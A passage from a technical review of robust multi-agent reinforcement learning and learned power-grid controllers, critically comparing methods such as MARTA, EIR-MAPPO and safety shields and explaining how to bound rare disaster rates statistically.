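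The value of −25 in the substation example adds the Switcher's penalty of 5 to the −30 that the team itself would get. A team that acted on these values would choose this state over one that guarantees −27, and would do worse. The neural version avoids this problem because its agents train on the team's reward alone.

### The convergence claim and its limits

Mguni and colleagues state that the operator behind MARTA is a contraction, that the game has a single value, and that the Q-learning rule converges to that value with probability one. They also claim convergence for the budgeted version and for linear function approximation, in which the Q-value is a weighted sum of fixed features.

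The simple argument for the κ-operator does not directly cover the Q-learning rule above, because F(s) comes from the current table without a discount. If two tables differ by 3 in every entry and F is the lower term in both, the new targets still differ by 3. With c = 0, the rule would never change a table filled with one very low number. A positive cost c prevents this failure because F is then higher than that number, so the entries can rise.

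The theorem for linear approximation uses a slightly different operator, which applies the minimum to the values of the next state and then discounts the result. This operator is a contraction for the same reason the κ-operator is. The theorem bounds the error of the learned values by 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error the chosen features allow, a factor of about seven when γ = 0.99.

The proofs also assume that the Switcher causes only a finite number of faults in total. This is a strong assumption for a power grid, which has to run for decades and never stops having faults. Mguni and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not extend directly to deep neural networks. They regard the theory as describing the problem that the neural version tries to solve.

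In that version, each agent has a normal policy and a faulty one, and a separate network controls the Switcher. The agents choose their actions before they know whether a fault will occur, so they have to prepare for it, whereas the formula for F lets them respond within the same step. A fault can also last more than one step. Mguni and colleagues tried probabilities between 0.5 and 0.95 that a fault ends at each step, so faults last one to two steps on average.

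### How much MARTA gained

Mguni and colleagues added MARTA to two standard team learners, VDN and QMIX. VDN sums the agents' individual Q-values into one team value, while QMIX combines them with a network. They tested it on Traffic Junction, Level-Based Foraging (agents must join forces to collect food), SimpleTag (pursuers chase an evader) and SMAC (battles from the game StarCraft II). The fault rate is the probability that an agent malfunctions at a given step. Scores are average returns with standard deviations over three training runs.

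| Task | Base learner | Fault rate | Without MARTA | With MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | QMIX | 0.1 | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 | 11.1% |
| Traffic Junction | VDN | 0.1 | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 | 37.8% |
| Foraging | QMIX | 0.2 | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 44.6% |
| Foraging | VDN | 0.4 | 0.94 ± 0.002 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 3.2% |
| SimpleTag | QMIX | 0.1 | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 | 21.4% |
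| SMAC, 3 units | QMIX | 0.2 | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 | 114.9% |
| SMAC, 3 units | VDN | 0.4 | 2.57 ± 3.14 | 5.57 ± 1.74 | 116.7% |
| SMAC, 8 units | QMIX | 0.2 | 4.18 ± 0.36 | 4.57 ± 0.45 | 9.3% |

MARTA improved the final return in every row, but the largest percentage gain, 116.7%, is among the least certain results. It is an increase of 3.00 over a baseline whose runs varied by more than that. With three runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1, so chance could easily explain it. For VDN in Traffic Junction, the difference is 15.2 with a standard error of about 1.4, so that gain is far more convincing despite being a smaller percentage.

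The 44.6% gain in foraging is also due in large part to a weak baseline. Plain VDN scored 0.94, the same as QMIX with MARTA, despite facing twice as many faults. In StarCraft, the team whose score doubled to 5.57 probably still lost most of its battles, if the usual benchmark's maximum return of 20 applies here.

These tests used the same kind of faults in training and testing, so the base learners could adapt to them too. This makes the comparison fairer than the grid-world tests in which only the κ-methods had information about the attacker. To test whether choosing the faults matters, Mguni and colleagues replaced the Switcher with a random trigger. The resulting team did much worse in SimpleTag, which suggests that the gain depends on practising faults at critical moments.

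The extra practice can slow learning. In Traffic Junction, QMIX with MARTA ended with a higher return, but its total return over training was 42% lower. The Switcher and the Adversary are needed only during training, so the finished policy runs about as fast as one trained without them.

### Faults unlike those in training

Mguni and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the faults between training and testing, comparing MARTA with EIR, an earlier method for teams with a hostile member. In one set of tests, the same agent could malfunction as in training, and the two methods did about equally well. In the other, any agent could malfunction at any step, and MARTA did better on all four tasks, with fewer collisions in Traffic Junction and more captures in SimpleTag.

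This is evidence that MARTA can handle faults in unpredictable locations. But the comparison favoured MARTA, because EIR assumes that one agent is hostile throughout an episode. Faults that move between agents violate this assumption, whereas the Switcher can produce them during MARTA's training. Mguni and colleagues also varied the fault rate in Traffic Junction. As faults became more frequent, QMIX got rapidly worse, but QMIX with MARTA did not. MARTA's results in that task still differed between matched and mismatched faults.

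### Working out which teammate is hostile

EIR takes its name from *ex interim* robustness, which means that agents act on what they have learned about their teammates so far. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) develops EIR and combines it with the team learner MAPPO to form EIR-MAPPO. A "Byzantine" agent may do anything, whether because of a malfunction or an attack. Before each episode, at most one agent secretly becomes hostile, and the others have to infer which one from its behaviour.

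Suppose an agent thinks a teammate has a 10% chance of being hostile. The teammate then walks away from a fight, which a loyal agent would do 5% of the time and a hostile one 60%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the teammate is hostile rises to 0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 57%. If it walks away from a second fight, the probability rises to 94%. The agent can cooperate fully at first and stop relying on the teammate as the evidence builds.

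These probabilities enter the value update. Let θ say which agent, if any, is hostile, and let b(θ) be the agent's current belief. In simplified notation, the value of a state is:

V(s, b) = Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_ā π̄(ā | θ) Q(s, ā, b)

Here ā is the joint action the team carries out, and π̄ combines the loyal agents' policies with the hostile agent's. The team chooses its part of π̄ to maximise the value, and the attacker chooses the rest to minimise it. This has the same form as the general κ-operator, an average over who is in control, but the weights come from observation instead of a fixed κ. Using observed weights only makes sense if control persists, because if the hostile agent were chosen at random at each step, past behaviour would not help predict who is hostile next.

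Li and colleagues prove that the value update converges if the sets of states, actions and beliefs are finite. Under technical assumptions, they prove that their neural version, which trains the attacker faster than the defenders, also converges. They also show that, in the long run, acting on updated beliefs is at least as good as acting on the initial probabilities. This result assumes that hostile behaviour eventually becomes distinguishable from normal behaviour. If an intruder copies the normal policy until the network is heavily loaded, the evidence comes too late.

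The beliefs are also approximate. To apply Bayes' rule, each agent would need to know how loyal and hostile teammates would behave, which the agent can't know after deployment. A separate network therefore estimates the beliefs. It was trained on episodes in which the hostile agent's identity was known.

Li and colleagues tested EIR-MAPPO on a simple matrix game, foraging with four agents, and a StarCraft battle of four units against three. They trained each method five times and attacked every agent in turn, which gives 20 attacks per method in the four-agent tasks. Against an attacker trained to defeat it, EIR-MAPPO came close to the best possible score in all three environments. It did as well as a version given the identity of the hostile agent.

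In one StarCraft attack, the hostile unit walked away and drew two teammates after it, leaving the last one to face three enemies alone. In another, units trained with a method that did not track beliefs mistook the hostile unit's advance for help. Two damaged units retreated and left another weakened teammate exposed. Teams trained with EIR-MAPPO kept concentrating their fire and protecting damaged units.

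The test also included teammates that acted at random, false observations, and attackers trained against other methods. Averaged over all these conditions, EIR-MAPPO scored modestly higher than the baselines in the matrix game (5.8%) and foraging (5.9%), and 25.5% higher in StarCraft, the most complex task.

### How far robustness carries over

EIR-MAPPO was not trained on false observations, but it withstood them in the 2023 tests. That result may not hold generally, because a much larger study, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), describes policies trained with EIR-MAPPO as still vulnerable to disturbed observations. Several researchers worked on both papers.

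The study covers 18 tasks with robot hands, groups of drones, traffic control and voltage control. Li and colleagues trained policies with 34 different settings, five times each, and evaluated them under 27 conditions. Multiplying these numbers gives the 82,620 experiments they report. Most of these are evaluations, and by the same arithmetic there were 3,060 trained policies. The conditions were normal operation and two tests for each of 13 disturbances:

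- six disturbances of the agents' observations;
- six disturbances of their actions;
- one change to the environment, such as a different mass or speed.

The disturbances of observations and actions affected either one agent or all of them. They were random, chosen greedily for immediate harm, or learned by an attacker. The action disturbances followed the same model as the κ-operator. An alternate controller had a weight of κ = 0.1 in every agent's policy, or κ = 0.2 in a single agent's policy.

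One test measured robustness, the return during a disturbance, and the other measured resilience, the return after the disturbance has stopped but left the system in a bad state. A grid operator needs both, because a controller that limits damage during a storm may still be unable to restore normal service. Some policies were robust but not resilient, often because their training included few abnormal states.

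Policies that performed well under normal conditions also tended to do well under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew stronger. Robustness to disturbed observations poorly predicted robustness to disturbed actions or a changed environment. Robustness also carried over poorly between disturbances of one agent and disturbances of all agents. Li and colleagues call these kinds of robustness uncorrelated, but their tests show only that the correlations between kinds are lower than those within one kind. The comparison of one agent with all agents also mixes the number of disturbed agents with the strength of the disturbance, which was greater for the single agent.

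Most of these policies were not trained against disturbances, so the study mainly shows whether robustness that arises by chance against one kind of disturbance extends to other kinds. It doesn't show whether training with a κ-operator or a learned adversary would help against dangers not covered in that training. The finding is still a reason not to assume that it would, and a team that copes with hijacked controllers may well fail when someone falsifies its measurements.

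The study also raises the question of whether tuning explains some of the gains reported for robust methods. Li and colleagues improved robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average by choosing the best training settings for each task, without changing the basic learning method. Part of this improvement comes from selecting policies by the same scores they then report, so it would probably shrink under new disturbances. Even so, ordinary tuning can produce gains comparable to many of MARTA's. Mguni and colleagues used the same settings with and without MARTA, but those settings may have suited one version better than the other.

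### Linked teams without spreading faults

Unlike a small grid world, these experiments can test agents that see only part of the situation, must act without knowing who has failed, and depend on teammates whose policies are also changing. A stalled car in Traffic Junction blocks a road that others need, and the loss of one StarCraft unit leaves the rest facing the same number of enemies. The StarCraft case comes closest to a cascade, because one loss puts more pressure on the survivors.

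In these experiments, one agent's malfunction does not cause another to malfunction. In MARTA, the Switcher picks at most one agent at a time, and that agent works normally again when the fault ends. In the 2025 study's voltage-control tasks, the agents are connected to the same grid, so one agent's actions affect conditions for the others, but the researchers still decided in advance which agents to disturb and how strongly.

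In the earlier two-component example, one failure was more likely to cause the other at high load, which gave the learner a reason to reduce the load in advance. In MARTA, the Switcher's penalty for a second fault is c at either load, so the team is not rewarded for making that fault less likely. One could change this by letting the Switcher choose only the first failure and using a physical simulation to determine which components fail next.

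## Evidence from simulated power grids

In the team experiments, researchers or a trained adversary decided which agent would fail. In a simulated power grid, one failure can cause the next without anyone choosing it, because the power from a lost line moves onto other lines and may overload them. Several groups have trained agents to cope with such failures. The studies closest to this topic use constraints, rewards or filters on actions for safety, and none uses a robust value update.

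### How a lost line overloads others

Electricity spreads over every available path in a grid, so operators can't choose which line carries it. More of it flows along paths with lower impedance (opposition to alternating current). Each line has a thermal limit on the power it can carry, and the line's loading is its flow divided by this limit. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) notes that a line that stays overloaded may disconnect.

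Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 240 MW from a group of power plants to a city. Each line carries 80 MW, or 80% of its limit. Then a storm takes out one line, and the other two carry 120 MW each. If one of these trips, the last line gets all 240 MW and trips as well, and the city loses power even though the storm damaged only one line.

How quickly this happens depends on how likely overloaded lines are to trip. In *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) assume that a line within its limit never trips, a line at 150% or more of its limit always trips, and a line in between trips with probability equal to twice its excess as a fraction of the limit. At 120%, each of the two remaining lines trips with probability 0.4, so there is a 64% chance of losing at least one in the first round. Their simulation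 repeats the draw while any line is overloaded, so without intervention the city will eventually lose its supply.

Operators guard against this with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one component. In the example, the rule caps the transfer at 200 MW, the most that two lines can carry. Each of the three lines then normally runs at 67% of its limit. At 240 MW, every line is still well within its limit, but the grid is no longer N-1 secure.

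The N-1 rule doesn't cover two losses at once. At 200 MW, losing two of the three lines would load the third to 200% of its capacity. Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, object that N-1 analysis assumes random, independent failures, whereas an attacker would pick several targets that do the most harm together. Checking every combination soon takes a lot of computation, because a grid with 20 lines has 20 possible single losses, 190 double losses and 15,504 ways to lose five lines. Real cascades often start with a single component, though. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) gives the example of a widespread outage that began when the Milagro–Zhoray transmission line failed.

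### No grid test of the κ-operator

Klima and colleagues designed the κ-operator with power grids in mind but tested it only in grid worlds. Five arXiv searches and one web search found no test of it on a power grid or any other network with cascades. The searches combined the operator's name or Klima's with terms such as "power grid", "cascading failure", "line outage" and "robust MDP". They could have missed unpublished work or a test under another name.

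Such a test would not be hard to set up. Many learners for grid control train in Grid2Op, a simulator associated with the French grid operator RTE. It calculates the power flows at each step, which typically represents five simulated minutes. Its small standard grid has 20 lines and 14 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and customers connect. In some studies, the learner can only disconnect one line or do nothing, which gives it 21 actions. Because these actions include disconnecting each line, the minimum in the κ-operator would cover every single-line outage without any change to the formula.

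In the three-line example, opening a line would probably cause a blackout at 240 MW but do no harm at 200 MW, so the κ-operator would lower the value of only the 240 MW state. Unlike the N-1 rule, it would not forbid that state. If one line is lost per year, the rate used earlier to estimate κ, a learner that receives one extra unit of reward per step at 240 MW would still choose to break the N-1 rule unless the penalty for a blackout exceeded about 100,000 units.

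The test would also need a realistic pattern of outages. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes a common one in Grid2Op. An opponent disconnects a random line from a fixed list, the simulator restores it after a set time, and the opponent must wait before attacking again. Such an outage lasts several steps, but the state already records which lines are out.

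### Worst-case attacks on generators

Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues come closest to the aim of a robust operator, because they train against the worst attack they can compute. They used two standard test grids, with 30 and 57 buses, and divided the problem into three stages:

1. An optimiser sets the output of each generator at the lowest cost within the grid's limits.
2. A second optimiser acts as the attacker. It cuts the output of chosen generators to raise costs and violate limits as much as possible, up to the equivalent of four whole generators.
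3. The learner controls large batteries, five on the smaller grid and four on the larger, to bring voltages and flows back within their limits as cheaply as possible.

The learner is an extended version of TD3, made safe by constraining its actions. Early in training, the method replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies all the limits. It then gradually blends in more of the original proposal, and after 100,000 steps it uses the proposal unchanged. Throughout training, it also penalises violations so that the neural network learns to stay within the limits without correction.

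Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues report that the trained learner satisfied every constraint in all 500 test scenarios, though elsewhere they give the number as 5,000. Even with no violation in 500 scenarios, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.6%. The learner's cost differed from that of exact optimisation by 5.2% on average on the 30-bus grid and 2.04% on the 57-bus grid.

The learner needed 0.21 milliseconds per decision. The paper reports that exact optimisation had 817 times the learner's computational burden, and a controller planning five steps ahead had 14,805 times. If these factors refer to running time, the two baselines need about 0.17 and 3 seconds per decision. Both are fast enough for a cascade with minutes between outages, so the speed advantage matters less on these small grids than the paper suggests, although it could matter on a national grid. The paper compares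 the learner only with solvers, so it doesn't show how much the constraint handling improves on ordinary TD3.

The test also favours the defender. The attacker can only target generators at buses that have a battery, so replacement power is available exactly where the loss occurs. Although the paper discusses cascading failures, overloaded lines stay in service in its model. In the paper's example, an attack raised the flow on one line from at most 35 MW to about 252 MW, which might well have tripped a real line. The most affected voltage fell only from 1.01 to 0.97 of its nominal value and stayed within the permitted range of 0.95 to 1.05.

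This method leaves TD3's value update unchanged, and the learner acts only after an attack. The learner can save battery charge for later attacks, but it cannot influence how the generators run beforehand, because the first stage sets their output as if no attack were possible. Using a robust update in that stage could make the grid less vulnerable from the start.

### Stopping a cascade by opening a line

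Zhou and colleagues (2025) simulate cascades directly. The state in their model includes every line lost so far and the loading of the remaining lines, whereas the model in the 2019 study of outage records, also led by Zhou, predicted the next outages from the most recent ones alone. After each round of simulated outages, the learner may open one more line or do nothing.

Opening a line during a cascade can help by changing where the power flows. Suppose a power plant supplies a town with 30 MW and a city with 120 MW. One line runs from the plant to the town (limit 50 MW), one from the plant to the city (limit 140 MW), and one between the town and the city (limit 50 MW). If all three have the same impedance, two-thirds of the power for each place takes the direct line and one-third goes through the other place.

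The line from the plant to the town therefore carries 60 MW, 20 MW for the town and 40 MW for the city, and is overloaded. If it trips, the plant's other line has to carry all 150 MW, 7% above its limit. If that line trips too, both places lose power. But if the controller opens the line between the town and the city, the town gets its 30 MW and the city its 120 MW directly from the plant, and both of the plant's lines are within their limits.

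Zhou and colleagues found the same effect on a grid of five buses and eight lines, small enough to solve exactly. After two lines had failed, opening another one stopped the cascade. For the standard 14-bus and 118-bus grids, they trained a neural network with PPO. To speed up learning, they started the network out strongly biased toward doing nothing and prevented it from choosing a line that was already out. The starting outages were one or two lines on the 14-bus grid and two to four on the 118-bus grid, with demand and generation varying as they would over a week.

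The experiments compared the trained learner with taking no action in 1,000 simulated cascades per grid. On the 118-bus grid, the learner clearly reduced the number of lines lost and the number of rounds a cascade lasted, but it reduced the loss of supply to customers only slightly. The results are shown only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

The weak result for customers follows from the reward, which is what makes the policy safe in this study. The reward subtracts 1 for each further round of outages and about 1 for each lost line. For lost supply, it subtracts only the share of the remaining load that the round cuts off, so the penalty for leaving half the customers without power is 0.5, less than for losing a single line. A separate penalty of 100 applies if the power-flow calculation has no solution, which would cover some complete collapses. Zhou and colleagues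 acknowledge that the low weight on load explains the small improvement.

*Mitigating Multi-Stage Cascading Failure by Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reported that a shallow network won 298 of 400 episodes and a deep one won 309, a difference small enough to be chance. *Optimal adaptive control of cascading power grid failures* (2010) tested a control rule computed by optimisation against no control in 1,000 cascades with random disturbances, and found the rule much more robust. Such a rule would be a far more demanding baseline for a learner than doing nothing.

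### Surviving a constant opponent

RTE has tested reinforcement learning agents for grid control in competitions since at least 2019. *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (2021) describes an agent that came second in accuracy and first in speed in the 2019 challenge. The agent failed in most test scenarios when it was trained without the changes based on operators' knowledge. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), a learned attack succeeded against several competition-winning agents, even without access to their neural networks.

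Peter and Korkali (2024) trained for much harsher conditions in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*. On the 14-bus grid, they raised the load by 25%, removed up to five lines at the start and let an opponent attack heavily loaded lines. Their learner has two PPO policies. A general policy acts while all lines are below a chosen loading threshold, and a critical policy takes over when any line exceeds it. The reward favours long survival and penalises overloads, and it discourages unnecessary switching.

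The table shows how many steps the grid survived on average, out of a maximum of 100.

| Lines lost at the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies | 95.10 | 98.97 | 99.05 | 99.13 | 99.11 |
| No controller | 70.20 | 37.45 | 15.28 | 4.56 | 0.93 |

The gap is very large, but it doesn't show that two policies are better than one, because the comparison includes no other learner. Oddly, the controlled grid survived slightly longer after losing five lines than after losing one, and the paper doesn't explain why.

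The opponent's strength is also uncertain. Peter and Korkali say that the opponent acts at every step. Taken literally, their formula makes it disconnect every line at once when none is heavily loaded, which no grid could survive. Yet a grid with no controller lasted 70 steps after one initial loss, so the opponent in the simulation must have been much weaker.

Cascades were "exceedingly rare" in this test because the opponent and the high load often brought down an uncontrolled grid in a single step. Peter and Korkali also tried rewarding the learner for minimizing cascading failures, but the resulting policies often let one catastrophic failure bring down the whole grid, since a collapsed grid can't have any further failures. They therefore went back to rewarding survival, which also reduced cascades. A κ-operator would not have prevented this, because it takes the reward as given and would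 have assigned the collapsed grid just as high a value.

### A filter on every action

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, leaves safety out of the policy and adds a separate filter, called a shield. The policy proposes an action, and the shield simulates its effect one step ahead. If any line would end up above 98% of its limit, the shield vetoes the action and the controller does nothing instead. (The main text also describes a search for a similar but safe action, but the appendix on the implementation mentions only doing nothing.)

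Malik compared a flat PPO policy, which chooses grid actions directly, with a hierarchical one, in which a high-level policy proposes a goal and a second layer carries it out. He trained both on the 14-bus grid, then tested them with a forced line outage and, without further training, on a larger grid. Episodes lasted up to 200 steps. Peak loading is the highest loading on any line during an episode, averaged over episodes.

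| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, no outage | flat | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| 14 buses, no outage | flat with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | – |
| 14 buses, line outage | flat | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 14 buses, line outage | flat with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| 14 buses, line outage | hierarchical with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
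| Larger grid, no outage | flat | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger grid, no outage | hierarchical | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Larger grid, no outage | hierarchical with shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The outage results support Malik's claim that flat policies are brittle, at least for this policy on this grid. The shield tripled the flat policy's survival time, but the average peak loading was still 14% above the limit. An outage can overload a line before the controller acts, and the shield's fallback of doing nothing won't relieve the overload. Only the hierarchical policy achieved full survival, and the shield overruled it just once in four episodes, so the policy's own actions must account for most of that result. Testing the policy under outages without the shield could confirm this, but Malik reports no such test.

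On the larger grid, the flat policy survived every episode and did about as well as the full system. Malik writes that flat policies failed under stress there too, but the only comparison he reports for that grid had no forced outages. The outage results are averages over 20 episodes with no measure of spread. The paper is a single-author preprint and needs more checking than most. It describes the larger grid as having 118 buses in one place and 59 lines in another, but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines. It also contains a leftover instruction to replace the figures.

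### Filters and robust updates compared

| Study | Buses | Failures in the test | Baseline | Source of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues | 30, 57 | worst-case attack on up to four generators | exact optimisation, planning controller | constraint |
| Zhou and colleagues | 14, 118 | one to four lines, then overloads | no action | reward |
| Peter and Korkali | 14 | one to five lines, then an opponent | no controller | reward and policy switching |
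| Malik | 14 | forced line outage | flat PPO | filter |

The main argument for a filter is that it works however bad the policy is. It needs only the current state and a model of the grid, so it can stop a dangerous command even if the policy is badly trained or facing a new situation. If the filter sits between the controller and the switches, it can also stop commands from a hijacked controller. Its rule is short enough for an engineer to check. Zhou and colleagues, who rely on the reward, also recommend a quick power-flow check before the grid carries out a learned action. A robust value update doesn't check actions before they are carried out, so if its Q-values are wrong in an unfamiliar state, a disastrous action may go through.

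A one-step filter, however, helps only while a safe action remains. In the three-line example, a 240 MW transfer loads every line to 80% of capacity, so the filter allows it. Suppose the storm then takes out a line, the power plants need ten minutes to reduce their output, and the overloaded lines will trip within five. Doing nothing leaves the two remaining lines at 120%, and opening one puts the last at 240%, so no action is safe. A robust update would have lowered the value of the 240 MW state in advance, and with a large enough penalty for a blackout, the controller would have kept the transfer at 200 MW.

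Malik's flat policy with the shield seems to have had this problem, with nearly 24 vetoes per episode and lines still overloaded. His hierarchical policy avoided such situations without using a robust update.

One could extend the filter to simulate every action together with every possible outage. The extended filter would have rejected the 240 MW state. For 21 actions and 20 lines, it needs 441 power-flow calculations per step for single outages, or 4,431 if double outages are included. With 1,000 lines, single outages alone require about a million. A robust update does the equivalent work during training, so the controller afterwards only has to compare the values of its actions. The update also covers more future steps than the extended filter and, unlike that filter, accounts for the probability of an outage.

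A grid could use both the filter and the κ-operator. But if the filter is active during training, the learner never carries out the worst actions, so the minimum in the κ-operator can't reflect how bad they are. The learner therefore has to train without the filter or receive simulated results for the vetoed actions.

The designer also has to decide which failures the filter would stop. If an intruder's commands go through the filter, the minimum should cover only the actions that the filter allows. A storm can disconnect any line regardless of the filter, so for storms the minimum should cover every line.

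In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini record the states in which a learner's actions were unsafe and start some later training episodes from them, reducing the share of these episodes to zero over time. On a grid with six substations, in 50 runs per method, this made both PPO and a related algorithm safer and raised their returns. The same technique could help a κ-learner learn the values of its worst actions quickly.

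### What the simulators leave out

The simulators in these studies calculate the power flows that a grid settles into after each change, but not how it gets there. In Zhou and colleagues' model, a controller has 10 to 20 minutes between rounds of outages, an interval typical of the records they cite. The Iberian blackout of 2025 spread through rising voltage within half a minute, and a simulator that trips lines only when they overload could not reproduce it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every cascade model simplifies the physics and that adding detail makes training much slower.

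Even the behaviour of overloaded lines is uncertain. *Robust Control of Cascading Power Grid Failures using Stochastic Approximation* (2015) allows for this by multiplying each flow by a random factor before deciding whether the line trips. Under the rule of Zhou and colleagues, a line at 120% of capacity trips with probability 0.4. That probability falls to 0.16 if the effective flow is 10% lower and rises to 0.64 if it is 10% higher. A learner trained with one fixed rule could therefore badly misjudge how much time it has to act. The 2015 paper computes a control that does well on average over these errors, but the four learning studies in the table do not test different tripping rules.

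Random outages are also an easy test, because the most damaging sequences are rare. *Real-Time Risky Fault-Chain Search Using Time-Varying Graph RNNs* (Dwivedi and Tajer, 2025) uses Q-learning to search for these sequences. The learner removes components one stage at a time to maximise the total loss of supply.

On a 39-bus grid, the best version found 1,200 sequences with a combined loss of 110 GW, compared with 61 GW for the best earlier method. The 1,200 worst sequences have a combined loss of about 876 GW, roughly eight times what the best version found. A controller that survives every sequence such a search can find may therefore still fail against worse ones.

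All four studies in the table used only simulated grids. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) claims to work in "real-world power grid operation settings", but it describes training in a simulator and gives no clear evidence of a live trial. Malik calls the real-world use of learned controllers "limited" and proposes studies with human operators as a next step.

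Marzari and colleagues, who helped develop a benchmark of nearly 100 grid tasks with grid operators, see the opacity of neural networks as a further obstacle. Operators are unlikely to accept advice they can't understand. A filter can report which line an action would have overloaded. But a robust Q-value lowers a state's rating without showing which failure was responsible, unless the designer also records the action that produced the minimum.

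## What a convincing test would have to show

No published study seems to have tested the κ-operator on a power grid, so a developer who wants to use it there will have to design a test. The design depends on what the developer wants to claim about the trained policy.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Better average return under attack | returns of the policy and of strong baselines under the same attacks, over enough episodes to include many disasters |
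| Fewer disasters | disaster counts for both policies, with the uncertainty of the difference |
| A limit on the disaster rate | an upper confidence limit from independent episodes with one frozen policy |
| Resistance to an unknown attacker | the worst result from several attackers trained against the finished policy, plus tests with failures unlike those in training |

Rare disasters make measured average return unreliable. Suppose a disaster lowers the return by 100,000 and happens once in 100,000 episodes, so it lowers the true average by 1. A test of 50,000 episodes has a 61% chance of containing no disaster. In such a test, a safer policy that gives up 0.5 per episode to remove the risk would look worse, although its true average is 0.5 higher. In small tasks, a value certificate can support a claim about average return, but not one about the disaster rate.

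Comparing disaster counts also takes a lot of data. If one policy has 10 disasters in 50,000 episodes and another has 20, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten.

A claim about a learning method requires many training runs, and more episodes don't make up for having too few. If one run in ten produces a dangerous policy, a developer who tests three runs has a 73% chance of missing the problem. Many episodes with the same controller are needed when the claim is only about that controller.

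### Disasters that have not happened yet

If the true disaster rate is p per episode, the chance of n independent episodes without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so that is the 95% upper limit on the disaster rate after n episodes without one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons for interpreting complication rates of zero.

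When disasters do occur, the limit is the highest rate at which so few of them would still have a 5% chance.

| Disasters seen | 95% upper limit | Limit after 50,000 episodes | Episodes needed for a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.00006 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.00009 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.00013 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 0.00021 | 10.5 million |

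If an episode represents one day of grid operation, 50,000 clean episodes are still consistent with a disaster rate as high as one every 46 years. Across 30 such grids, that would be one every 18 months. This upper limit holds only for the attacks and operating conditions in the test. If the episodes reuse the same few hundred days of demand data, they are not independent and the true limit is higher. If the developer changes the policy after a disaster, the count of clean episodes starts again from zero.

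Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* how easily ordinary testing misses failures. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to stand without falling, using fewer than 300,000 episodes. The trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. When they compared 50 versions of the agent, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36.

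### Making disasters common in simulation

Importance sampling makes disasters frequent in simulation and then corrects for the higher frequency. The tester draws episodes from a distribution h that favours dangerous conditions, instead of from the real distribution f. Each episode x gets the weight w(x) = f(x)/h(x), and the estimated disaster rate is:

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) D(xᵢ)

D is 1 for an episode with a disaster and 0 otherwise. If the simulator makes an event a hundred times too common, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of an event.

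Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the real κ is 0.00001. Exactly one attack then occurs in about 0.1% of episodes. If the simulator raises κ to 0.01, this happens in 37% of episodes, and each of them gets a weight of about 0.0027. If 1,000 simulated episodes contain 50 disasters, all in episodes with exactly one attack, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0027 / 1,000 = 0.000135. Without importance sampling, seeing one such disaster would take about 7,400 episodes on average.

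Uesato and colleagues chose which starting conditions to favour using a network trained on failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for a simulated racing car. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures.

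The estimate is correct on average only if h gives some probability to every route to disaster. Even then, it can be badly wrong in practice if h makes one of those routes very unlikely. Suppose a grid's voltage is normally distributed, and the grid collapses if the voltage is four standard deviations above the mean or three below. The high-voltage route has a probability of 0.00003 and the low-voltage route 0.00135. A tester who expects only high voltage to cause trouble centres the simulated values four standard deviations above the mean. Half of the samples then end in collapse, but only about one in 780 billion reaches the low-voltage threshold. The estimate settles near 0.00003, less than a fortieth of the true rate.

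Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) analyse problems of this form in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. They prove that the estimate settles near the probability of the sampled route while the usual measure of its error looks reassuring. To correct this, they train a classifier that encloses all the failures, which turns the estimate into an upper limit. The guarantee assumes that any condition more extreme than a failure is also a failure. Power grids can violate this, because losing one more line sometimes stops a cascade.

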